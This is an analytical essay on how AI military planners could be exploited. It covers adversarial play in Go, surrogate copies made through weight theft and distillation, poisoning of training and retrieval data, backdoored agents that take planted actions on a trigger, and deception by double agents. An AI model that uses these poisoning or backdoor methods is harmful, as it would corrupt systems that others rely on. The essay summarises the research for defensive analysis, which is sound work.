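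A planner's owner can also update it, which might spoil an enemy's preparations, because different versions of a program can have different flaws. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that beat the final version of KataGo did poorly against a much earlier one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still probing it. But the ring attack worked again after every KataGo update that researchers tested. An enemy who had to start again after each update would need time more than luck, and might not have enough of it in a short war.

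War offers far more possible moves than Go, so an AI planner probably has more flaws, though they are probably also harder to find. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easiest places to build a robust program, because an attacker has few legal moves each turn and the program plays so much better than people. They expect that if researchers can't protect a program in Go, protecting one in open-ended tasks will be even harder. An AI planner would also have had much less practice than KataGo, whose current training run has produced more than 95 million games under exact rules. But if nobody can simulate a war well enough to train a good planner, an attacker also can't test a trick well enough to be sure it will work.

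Hidden information hinders the attacker too. In the ring attack, the adversary could see the whole board and check at every move whether KataGo was responding as intended. An enemy commander has to judge an AI planner's response from reports that may be wrong or late. Rubin's exploiter shows that a program can learn to exploit an opponent without seeing everything, but only after the same unlimited practice against an unchanging version of that opponent.

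A mistake in war may also be easier to survive than one in Go. KataGo lost the game once it lost its ring of stones, but an army that loses a division in a trap can often fight on. If that army fully defers to an AI planner, though, it might keep falling into the same trap, as a frozen version of KataGo did hundreds of times, until someone updated the planner. A human observer might notice the trap sooner, as amateur Go players do.

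A failed attempt to exploit a planner can also do the attacker serious harm. KataGo's adversary played so badly otherwise that it lost whenever its trick failed, but a program isn't harmed by losing a game of Go. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of winning a war by ordinary means. It could instead rely entirely on a trick that wins the war 97% of the time if the planner has a certain flaw, and loses it if the flaw is absent. The trick improves the country's chances only if it is more than 41% sure that the flaw is there (0.40/0.97). If hardening the planner cuts the trick's success rate to 56%, the country has to be 71% sure, and at 42% it has to be 95% sure.

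The success rates behind these numbers come from Go, and nobody knows what they would be in war. But the numbers show how hardening a system could deter an enemy from relying on a flaw even if the flaw remains, especially if the enemy has few chances to test whether it can exploit it. A competent enemy would try to reduce the risk by using a small part of its force to exploit the flaw and fighting normally with the rest. KataGo's adversary couldn't do this because it could barely play Go.

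## Whether a rival can copy the planner and prepare attacks in advance

KataGo's adversary learned to win by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of the program. A rival can't practice this way during a war, but he could beforehand if he had a copy of the AI planner. Suppose the planner blunders in one situation out of 10,000. A rival who watches it make 20 decisions has about a 0.2% chance of seeing the blunder. If he simulated a million decisions on a copy, he would see it about 100 times, and he could rerun each case until he knew what caused it, without the planner's owner seeing any of this.

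Researchers call a copy or imitation used in this way a surrogate model. A surrogate could change the outcome of the deference game. In an earlier example, the rival had a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would cause a loss of 6. After subtracting what a human staff would lose to similar tricks, the extra loss from deferring, *x*, was 0.9. If a surrogate doubled the rival's chance to 60%, *x* would rise to 2.7 and keeping human judgment would become the dominant strategy, but a military that didn't know about the surrogate would continue to defer.

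Rivals imitate human staffs too, usually by having their own officers play the enemy in exercises. But those officers can't play out a million campaigns, and the people they imitate change jobs every few years.

### Ways to obtain a copy

A rival would get the most complete copy of the planner by stealing its weights. It could then run the planner as often as it liked. It could also search inside the network for weaknesses, which KataGo's attackers did not do when they trained their adversary. Kunertova lists theft of weights by spies or hired hackers among the ways to attack NATO's AI. The files are large, which makes them hard to smuggle out of a data centre, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing them first makes theft easier.

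No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. In the nearest case, an American court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026. *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* (Underhill, 2026) reports that he stole thousands of confidential AI documents, which prosecutors said he used to support a startup in China. Such documents can help someone build a model, but a rival could not practice attacks against them. Even a rival with stolen weights would have to guess the planner's instructions and the reports it receives, which also affect its decisions.

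A rival may be able to get much of the planner without stealing anything. Planners at US Forces Japan used a version of Claude, which Anthropic also sells to the public. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions a Chinese unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so American researchers can download one and test attacks on their own computers. A military adds its own data, instructions and software to such a base model, and these additions may remove some of the model's flaws. The rival can't tell which flaws remain without access to the finished system.

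Another route is distillation, training one model on another's answers. It requires many questions but no access to the weights. This works on commercial models because they answer anyone who gets an account. The enemy could not question a planner on a classified network, so it would have to move troops and watch how the planner's army responded. Each such test is expensive, and the result may be hard to interpret.

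Distillation is also better at copying skills than mistakes. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that it can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. An attacker cares less about the copy's skill than about whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. If he queries the planner mostly about ordinary situations, the copy will handle those the same way but may not reproduce the planner's rarer mistakes. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, for example, never showed up in its ordinary games.

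Some quirks may still carry over from the original model to the copy. When a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got several Chinese models to talk about their origins, Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung (2026) treats these answers as evidence of distillation, but the models could also have picked up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online. If Cheung is right, a Chinese planner built on a model distilled from Claude might share some of Claude's weaknesses, and Americans too could look for them in the original.

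A rival with no access to any related model can still build a surrogate from published doctrine, exercises and past operations. A Hudson Institute essay from around early 2024 describes a Chinese military paper in which the PLA experimented with commercial language models as a way to outwit opposing forces. Such a surrogate can learn simple habits quickly. If a planner guards one of two posts 70% of the time, a rival who has watched only three raids has a 78% chance of identifying the weaker post. But the surrogate could reproduce a rare blunder only by luck, because the record it learned from would probably contain no example.

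### Who accuses whom of copying

The largest known copying campaigns targeted commercial models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. By another estimate, DeepSeek had used only 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training that taught its R1 model to imitate worked solutions.

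CNAS notes that in April the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of such copying, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI said it had shut down a campaign to expose its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of the users to Moonshot. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, but no break-in and no access to stored chats.

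China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, state-run Global Times). Moonshot has denied building its models this way. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports a newer allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship model, but notes that the allegation rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs to support it.

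The accusers have commercial or political interests, and how much the accused benefited is unknown. CNAS explains that measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The allegations matter for military planning because, if they are even roughly accurate, a determined organisation in a country that Anthropic does not serve can still put millions of questions to Anthropic's models.

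Cheung also describes a paper in which researchers from two Chinese military universities and an undisclosed PLA unit distilled several models into a stand-in, then built tools to attack the stand-in. Cheung thinks the aim was to get better at copying closed models. Someone preparing an attack on a planner could follow the same steps. However, Cheung does not report whether the tools worked on the original models, or say that any of those models planned military operations.

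### Whether an attack on a copy works on the original

The clearest measurements come from Go. Wang and colleagues took the adversary that beat KataGo by encircling its rings of stones and, without further training, played it against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97.3% against KataGo. It had learned to choose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs replied differently. An enemy that rehearsed a precise sequence of moves against one planner might do just as badly against another.

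The idea behind the attack transferred to other programs much better than the adversary did. The strong player on the research team also used the ring trick to beat Leela Zero, even when the program searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have beaten the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. These wins show that the weakness was widespread, though not how reliably a person could beat each program. A person who understands a trick can adjust when the opponent replies unexpectedly, and a general could do the same with an idea he found by testing a surrogate.

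The programs all played the same game and learned it by similar methods. Planners trained by rival militaries on different wars might share fewer weaknesses. Two versions of one planner would probably share more. The adversary trained against the final KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through the program's training, although it failed against a much earlier one.

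Evidence about language models is harder to apply. Cheung cites a survey by PLA engineers that proposes packing known methods of breaking a model's safety rules into small, fast tools that can attack continuously. The engineers claim that these tools work very well even against commercial models with strong safety training, but Cheung gives no success rates. An attacker can also see at once whether he has made a chatbot answer a forbidden question, but may wait weeks to learn whether he has made a planner misplace a division.

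A rival could test a surrogate before relying on it by flying a patrol near the border or moving some ships, then comparing the response with the surrogate's prediction. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the surrogate is accurate. If an accurate surrogate would be right 90% of the time and a poor one half the time, five correct predictions in a row would raise that estimate to 89%. But these tests only show how the planner responds to patrols and ship movements. To find out whether the planner shares the surrogate's worst blunder, the rival would have to create the situation that triggers it, and the planner's owner might then notice the blunder and fix it. The rival may therefore start a war with almost no evidence that the planner has the flaw the attack depends on.

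### Secrecy, private data and updates

The obvious defence is secrecy. In her report for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova advises NATO to keep its sensitive AI opaque, which she calls "deter by ambiguity". She also advises it to show its resilience publicly and warn that deliberate interference with decision-support systems could have serious consequences, without saying exactly what would trigger them.

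Keeping a planner's workings secret is expensive, and a rival can still see what the army does. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI developers could protect their technical know-how, sets out five levels of security. The first two are ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated, shielded buildings, government vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would probably slow research. Militaries already follow such rules, but a commercial company that supplies a planner's base model mostly does not, and its engineers may know a good deal about how the planner reasons. The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of learning secrets through people, for instance from a careless conversation.

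A military can also train its planner on private data, such as classified exercises and war plans, so that it behaves differently from the public base model. A rival's surrogate would then lack whatever the planner learned from that data. But fewer outsiders can test such a planner for flaws. The weights may also retain traces of the war plans, so someone who stole them could learn about the plans as well as practice against the planner.

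For commercial models, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could make a copy less useful, and an attacker who knows about the practice might hesitate to base a campaign on a copy he can't be sure is accurate. But a company that mistakes an ordinary customer for a copier will give that customer bad answers. Protection at one company can also push copiers to another. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic claims that new safeguards cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%, but sources thought this had driven the Chinese companies towards OpenAI.

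Frequent updates to the planner make a rival's old surrogates less accurate, but an attacker may adapt, as happened with KataGo. A rival may also get access to a new version quickly. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Suppose a rival needs two months with each new version of a planner to develop a working attack. If the military updates the planner every six months, the rival has an attack ready for four months out of six. Updating every three months cuts this to one month in three, but a rival who intends to start the war can wait for that month. The military would have to update at least every two months to prevent this, which would leave little time to test each version before relying on it, and a hurried update might introduce a worse flaw than the one it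 removed.

### When random choice helps

A planner that chooses at random can stay unpredictable even if the enemy has a perfect copy of it, as with the coin toss in the guarding example. But military options, unlike the guard's two posts, usually differ in value.

Suppose an army can advance along an eastern or a western road, and the enemy can block one of them. The eastern road is worth 10 to the army if open, and a block lowers either road's value by 6. Always taking the eastern road gives the army 4 if the enemy predicts it, and an average of 7 if the enemy blocks a road at random. Choosing the road by a fair coin toss gives the same average whichever road the enemy blocks, and that average depends on the western road's value.

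| Value of the western road if open | Average result of a coin toss | The coin toss is better if the chance of being predicted is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | anything above 0 |
| 8 | 6 | above 33% |
| 5 | 4.5 | above 83% |
| 3 | 3.5 | never |

When the roads are equally good, the army loses nothing by randomising. When the western road is worth 5, randomising loses 2.5 points against an enemy who can't predict the planner and gains half a point against one who can. When the western road is worth 3, randomising is a mistake even if the enemy has a perfect copy of the planner, because a blocked eastern road is still better than an open western one.

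Choosing at random among highly rated plans also has practical problems. Software often produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so a thief who stole both the planner and that value could reproduce its choices. An army would need a source of randomness that nobody could copy along with the program. Randomising also doesn't protect against a hidden blunder if every plan the planner rates highly leads into the same trap.

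Human review could weaken this defence. Officers would be tempted to overrule a toss that picked the worse road, and if they always did so, the army would always take the eastern road again. A fully deferring command would follow the toss. To keep the benefit, officers would have to decide before the toss whether both options were acceptable, and then follow the result.

### Deterrence when a rival thinks it can predict you

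A surrogate could also affect whether a war starts. The Hudson Institute essay argues that leaders in Beijing or Pyongyang might discount American threats if they believed they could use AI to predict what the United States would do. Their belief would have this effect even if the predictions were wrong.

Suppose an attacker would gain 3 if the defender did not fight back and lose 7 if it did. Attacking has a positive expected value only if the chance of a response is below 30%. If the true chance is 60%, the attacker would lose 3 on average, and it would not attack if it knew this. But if its surrogate gives an estimate of 10%, it will expect to gain 2 and attack. Deterrence then fails because of an error in the attacker's surrogate, which the defender has never seen.

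An accurate surrogate can also harm a defender by exposing a bluff. It would help a defender who intended to fight, by convincing a rival who had doubted this. According to the essay, AI could strengthen deterrence in this way as well as weaken it, and nobody knows which effect will prevail.

Full deference would give a rival more reason to trust its surrogate of the planner, because no officer would change the planner's decisions at the last moment. But a surrogate of a campaign planner predicts how the United States would fight, and the rival may misread this as evidence of whether it would fight. For example, if the surrogate predicted that the planner would pull ships back from an exposed base in the first week of a war, the rival might conclude that the United States would not fight for the base, even though the planner was only saving the ships for a later counterattack and the president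 would decide whether to go to war.

The essay recommends more talks between American and Chinese officers, and wargames that test how language models' predictions affect leaders' decisions. Talks might reveal that a rival trusted its surrogate too much, but correcting the surrogate would be harder. The ambiguity Kunertova describes is meant for an adversary who knows it can't see inside NATO's systems, but one with a convincing surrogate may think it can. To prove the rival wrong, a government might have to disclose how its planner behaves, which would help the rival build a better copy.

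## Whether the planner's data can be corrupted

A rival who can't copy an AI planner may still be able to plant false material in the data it is trained on or consults, an attack researchers call data poisoning. The attack's value depends on which data the rival can reach and whether they can cause a mistake that helps them rather than one that is merely strange.

### From source to decision

Four kinds of data shape the decisions of a planner built on a language model. A company first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The military then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller collection of its own. During operations, the planner receives live reports from sensors, units and spies. It may also search a library or the web and read what it finds before it answers, a process called retrieval.

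| Data | Who can write to it | What a corruption could achieve | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish on the web | A planted response to a trigger, or a slant on some subject | As long as the military uses that model |
| Fine-tuning data | Officers, contractors who label examples, infiltrators and hackers | The same, but on military subjects | Until the military retrains the model |
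| Live intelligence | The enemy, through decoys, forged signals and double agents | A wrong picture of where forces are and what they intend | Hours to weeks |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose documents reach the library or the search results | A wrong answer to a particular question | Until someone removes the documents |

The data that is easiest for a rival to corrupt has the least direct effect on the planner's decisions. A rival can publish a web page today, but he can't choose which company's model will train on it or whether a headquarters will ever use that model. A false report about a division can change a plan within the hour, but the rival has to send it through a channel the planner's military trusts.

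False reports also fool human staffs, so they may add little to *x*, the extra loss from deferring to the planner. Poisoned training data mainly endangers the planner.

### Planted text in training data

By 2023, researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, but few had examined how an attacker could get it into a huge training set collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways. Many large image collections were only lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and change what they showed. For $60, the researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two popular collections. An attacker could also make a false edit to Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, and the edit would stay in the copy after editors had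 corrected the article. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the checks they recommended.

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a large language model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one, even though the large model learns from more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a common measure of a model's size). In each model's training text they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much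 clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing Meta model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. A military therefore can't rely on volume to dilute a few bad records. But an attacker needs an infiltrator or a hacker to reach classified records, and a collection of exercise reports may be small enough for people to check, unlike the web. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route much less.

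The figure of 250 comes from tests of simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it may not hold more widely. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning varied with model size and with how far training had progressed, but it measured general damage to a model's handling of clean text, not its response to a trigger. The most important gap in the 2025 study is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. They did find that further clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

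Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. When given an ordinary-looking trigger, the agent with 4 billion parameters took the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test tasks, compared with 52% and 13% for the two smaller agents. The backdoor therefore survived better in larger models. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

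This result is more worrying for militaries than the earlier one, but it has limits. The main experiments used roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly's 250 documents, although the largest model still showed some effect with about as much as Souly used. A trigger that does not occur in normal text worked on only about 10% of tasks. A headquarters that asks for one plan also gives a backdoor fewer chances to work than 32 attempts would.

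### From a trigger to a bias

In all these experiments, a trigger produces a predetermined behaviour. A planner that wrote gibberish on the first day of a war would be a nuisance, but the staff would notice at once and switch it off. An attacker would want something subtler, such as a planner that for years underestimated the attacker's willingness to fight over one island, without anyone noticing.

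In the closest laboratory test of a planted opinion, the opinion was about companies. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) began by testing whether comments that strangers leave on ordinary websites could end up in training data. They simulated the whole process of collecting and filtering web text, without posting anything on real sites, and estimated that planted comments could survive on about 0.13% of pages. Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of the documents in one open training collection.

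They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one firm over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of this text, the largest model preferred the favoured firm in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest kept under 15%.

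Across the two studies, larger models therefore retained the triggered action better than smaller ones did, but retained the planted preference less well. The studies used different models and training methods, so this contrast may not generalize. One plausible explanation is that instruction tuning trains a model extensively to answer questions evenhandedly, but doesn't remove its response to a trigger that never appears during tuning. A country's name could in principle be a trigger, since it is ordinary text, but neither study tried to attach a slanted military judgment to one.

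States already influence models on a much larger scale, apparently without trying to. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a widely used open training collection for text that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% of the documents that mentioned them.

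They tested the effect of such text by giving Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its original training, additional pretraining on state-scripted news and then standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions asked in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web text also shifted its answers in that direction, but less. The slant survived post-training, unlike most of the preference for Boeing. However, they added the articles late in the model's training, when new material may have more influence.

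Commercial models show a similar pattern. On their project's website, Waight and colleagues report that human judges who did not know an answer's original language rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

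This lasting bias about one country is closer to what a strategist would need. But a favorable answer about China's political system is very different from a wrong forecast of what its army will do. An American staff working in English would also see less of the bias. Outsiders found it by asking the same questions in two languages, and any military could repeat that test. A false belief about one island's garrison would be harder to find, because testers would have to think of asking about it.

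A rival trying to plant such a belief would need five steps to succeed. The rival's text would have to pass the filters and end up in the model the other side later chose. The belief would then have to survive post-training and fine-tuning, go undetected in testing, and change an important decision. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would work about 3% of the time. Planting text is easy enough that a rival might try anyway, but it would be foolish to start a war relying on its success.

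### The Pravda network and gaps in the record

Retrieval is a quicker route, because a false document can influence an answer as soon as the system finds it. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is partly why researchers suspect the articles are meant for machines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, by the researchers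 who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, describes only a "potential intent".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. The NewsGuard passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning what they find when they search, although news coverage often described the problem as corrupted training data.

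*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a research note in Harvard's Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, from Britain and Switzerland, and repeated them to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed, and the two groups overlapped slightly. The note criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as false.

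They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All but a few of the 34 answers that cited the network were responses to narrow questions about details mainstream outlets had not covered. If the network had groomed the models in general, its sites should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. The sample was small and the chatbots are now old, but the study's design supports this explanation better than NewsGuard's test supports grooming. Neither test could show what the models had learned in training, because the chatbots could search the web.

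An AI planner may need facts that few reliable people publish, such as the depth of water at a minor port or the mood of a provincial garrison, and the enemy may know better than anyone where these gaps are. Lawfare describes how a claim repeated across fringe sites can fill such a gap until AI systems pass it on. Sometimes one government writes much of the text about a whole region. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. It also found that letting a model retrieve state media aimed at foreigners widened the differences between its answers in different languages.

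A few planted documents can mislead a system that searches the collection containing them. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question misled a retrieval system more than 90% of the time. The attacker had to know the question, however, and a military can keep its planner off the open web, though it then loses much useful open-source intelligence. Officers who can see the retrieved documents might notice that all five have no clear origin, but under full deference nobody reads them before the order goes out.

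### Double agents

Enemies have long planted false information in military intelligence files. During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, came to control practically all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to send false reports. The most successful was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He invented more than twenty informants and made them credible by sending a lot of true information that was either harmless or too late to use. On the night of the Normandy landings, he tried to send his German controllers a warning, timed to be too late to help them much. Three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, but other deceptions supported the same story, and nobody can isolate how much his reports contributed.

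Garbo's case shows how a planner that weighs sources by their past accuracy can be deceived. His true reports made his later lies more credible. The same method would work on software that scored him automatically, and the software might rate him as reliable more consistently than a suspicious officer would. It might also compare his reports with thousands of others, which no German officer could do, but that would have helped only if some of those reports came from sources the British did not control.

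Suppose a planner estimates a 20% chance that the enemy's main force is in the north, and then receives three reports that it is. Each source is right 80% of the time. If the sources are independent, the chance rises to 94%. If all three are repeating one original source, it rises only to 50%. If the enemy wrote all three and would have sent them regardless of where its forces were, they carry no information and the chance stays at 20%. A planner that treats the enemy's reports as independent and reliable will therefore estimate 94% when the chance is still 20%.

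### Provenance, independent sources and anomaly checks

One defence is to record each piece of data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. For training data, Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever the content does, so that users can check that a page hasn't changed since the dataset's makers saw it. For sources such as Wikipedia, they suggested waiting before using new edits, to give moderators time to remove false ones. Graf and colleagues suggested rating pages lower if anyone can comment on them without logging in. The PLA also appears to value such records. Defense One mentions recent Chinese guidance on how units should collect, label and track their data from start to finish.

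Provenance shows where a report came from but not whether it is true. A perfect record of the messages that the double agent Garbo sent to German intelligence in the Second World War would have confirmed that he sent them, without revealing that he was working for the British.

Filtering by source has a similar weakness. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the model's training data. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web, so a filter based on web addresses would miss most of the state text. Removing all of it could also make a planner worse at predicting the Chinese government's behaviour, because that requires knowing what the government tells its own people. Labelling such text as state media would probably serve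 a military better than deleting it.

Independent sources protect against a forger who controls only some of them. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, recommends using different and independent kinds of sensing, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. A forged radio message reporting forces in a field is easier to doubt if satellite imagery shows the field is empty. Before treating a planner's sources as independent, someone has to trace each report to its origin, because two agencies may have bought the same commercial imagery, or two models may have learned from the same web text.

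Defense One also recommends software that looks for anomalies, or data that doesn't fit the usual pattern. Because planted reports are rare, most of the alarms may be false. If 10 reports in 10,000 are planted, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. The true reports that matter most in war also tend to look odd. News of a surprise attack fits no pattern, and an enemy who understood the detector could try to make his real preparations look like a forgery.

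Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 1942 the Germans captured a Dutch radio operator for the Special Operations Executive, Britain's sabotage service, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the security check that was supposed to show he was free, but headquarters in London carried on and sent dozens more agents, whom the Germans captured.

A fully deferring command would have to decide in advance how its planner treats flagged reports. If the planner ignores them all, an enemy can deprive it of accurate information by making true reports look false. If it treats them like any other report, the detector is useless. The planner could instead give flagged reports less weight and avoid moves that would be disastrous if the reports were false, such as sending the last reserve to Calais. Someone would have to identify those moves beforehand, but an officer wouldn't have to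 approve each decision.

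## Whether an AI planner is harder to deceive than a human staff

An enemy can mislead a headquarters without planting false reports. Suppose the enemy sends a real division north, and the planner's sensors count every vehicle correctly. The planner still has to work out why the division moved, because sensors cannot observe intentions. If the enemy moved it only to draw the planner's reserve away from the south, accurate data helps the enemy. Better sensors, which might have exposed the decoy guns at Zhurihe, would only give the planner a clearer view of this division.

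### Deceiving with real activity

American doctrine sums up deception as "see, think, do". The enemy sees something, draws a conclusion and acts on it. A deceiver plans in the opposite order, deciding first what he wants the enemy to do, then what the enemy would have to believe, and finally what to show him. Edmondson (2020), in *Deception Through Perception*, a monograph written at the US Army's staff college, argues that the target must also have the authority to order the action, so convincing a junior analyst is useless unless the belief reaches a commander who can give that order.

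Strengthening a belief is easier than replacing it. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), a paper about how to mislead hackers, takes this principle from military deceivers, who tell stories that fit what the opponent already believes. The opponent then helps the deceiver by explaining away reports that don't fit.

The deceiver must also choose between confusing the enemy and misleading him. If the deceiver threatens five places, the enemy may spread out his forces or wait for more information, and either reaction helps the deceiver. If the deceiver points to one wrong place, the enemy may leave the right one almost undefended. Misleading the enemy gives the deceiver a larger advantage but is riskier, since an enemy who recognizes the deception learns where the attack will not come.

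In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025), an intelligence trainer at the US Army's National Training Center, suggests that a battalion relay its command post's real radio traffic through a decoy site. Enemy sensors would correctly locate the transmitter, but analysts would wrongly conclude that the commander was there. Real air defences near the decoy would shoot at drones sent to check, which would make the site look more valuable. Dolan judges a deception by what the enemy does, but he reports no trial of this one.

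### Operation Fortitude

In the spring of 1944, the Allies used Operation Fortitude to keep German forces away from Normandy, where they were preparing to land. Its main story was that the Allies would land in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. German commanders already thought this the most likely place, so the Allies only had to sustain that belief. They aimed the story at Hitler, who could decide where the reserves went.

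Some of the evidence was real. General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to play a leading part in the invasion, was in England, nominally commanding an army group in the south-east. Allied bombers hit targets around Calais as well as in Normandy. Other evidence was fake, including dummy landing craft and radio traffic from divisions that did not exist, and double agents such as Garbo backed it up. A separate part of Fortitude spread confusion by threatening Norway, to hold German divisions there.

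The story survived the landings because it could explain Normandy as a diversion. Imagine a German analyst who, just after the first landings, thinks there is a 70% chance that Normandy is a diversion. If each day's reinforcements are twice as likely in a main attack as in a diversion, that chance falls to about 7% after five days. But an analyst who believes the Allies have enough divisions for two invasions would be less surprised to see those reinforcements in a diversion. If they are only 1.1 times as likely in a main attack, the chance is still 59% after five days. The invented divisions therefore kept the story believable when the evidence against it was strongest.

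Edmondson writes that Hitler kept most of his forces and his reserve focused on Calais, which delayed their use against the landings. An AI planner that updated its estimates without error could have made the same mistake if it had accepted the invented divisions as real.

### What changes when the target is an AI planner

A deceiver has to know what the target expects. In 1944 the Allies could check what the Germans expected by decrypting their messages. A rival with a good surrogate of an AI planner could query it thousands of times to learn where the planner would predict an attack and which movements would change that prediction. Without a surrogate, the rival could hold exercises and watch the response, as Egypt did along the Suez Canal before the 1973 war. Jacob Simpson claims in The Forge that an AI system whose warning thresholds the enemy knows could be "more exploitable than a human".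 He gives no comparison, but a fixed threshold is easier to stay below than an officer's changing sense of what looks odd.

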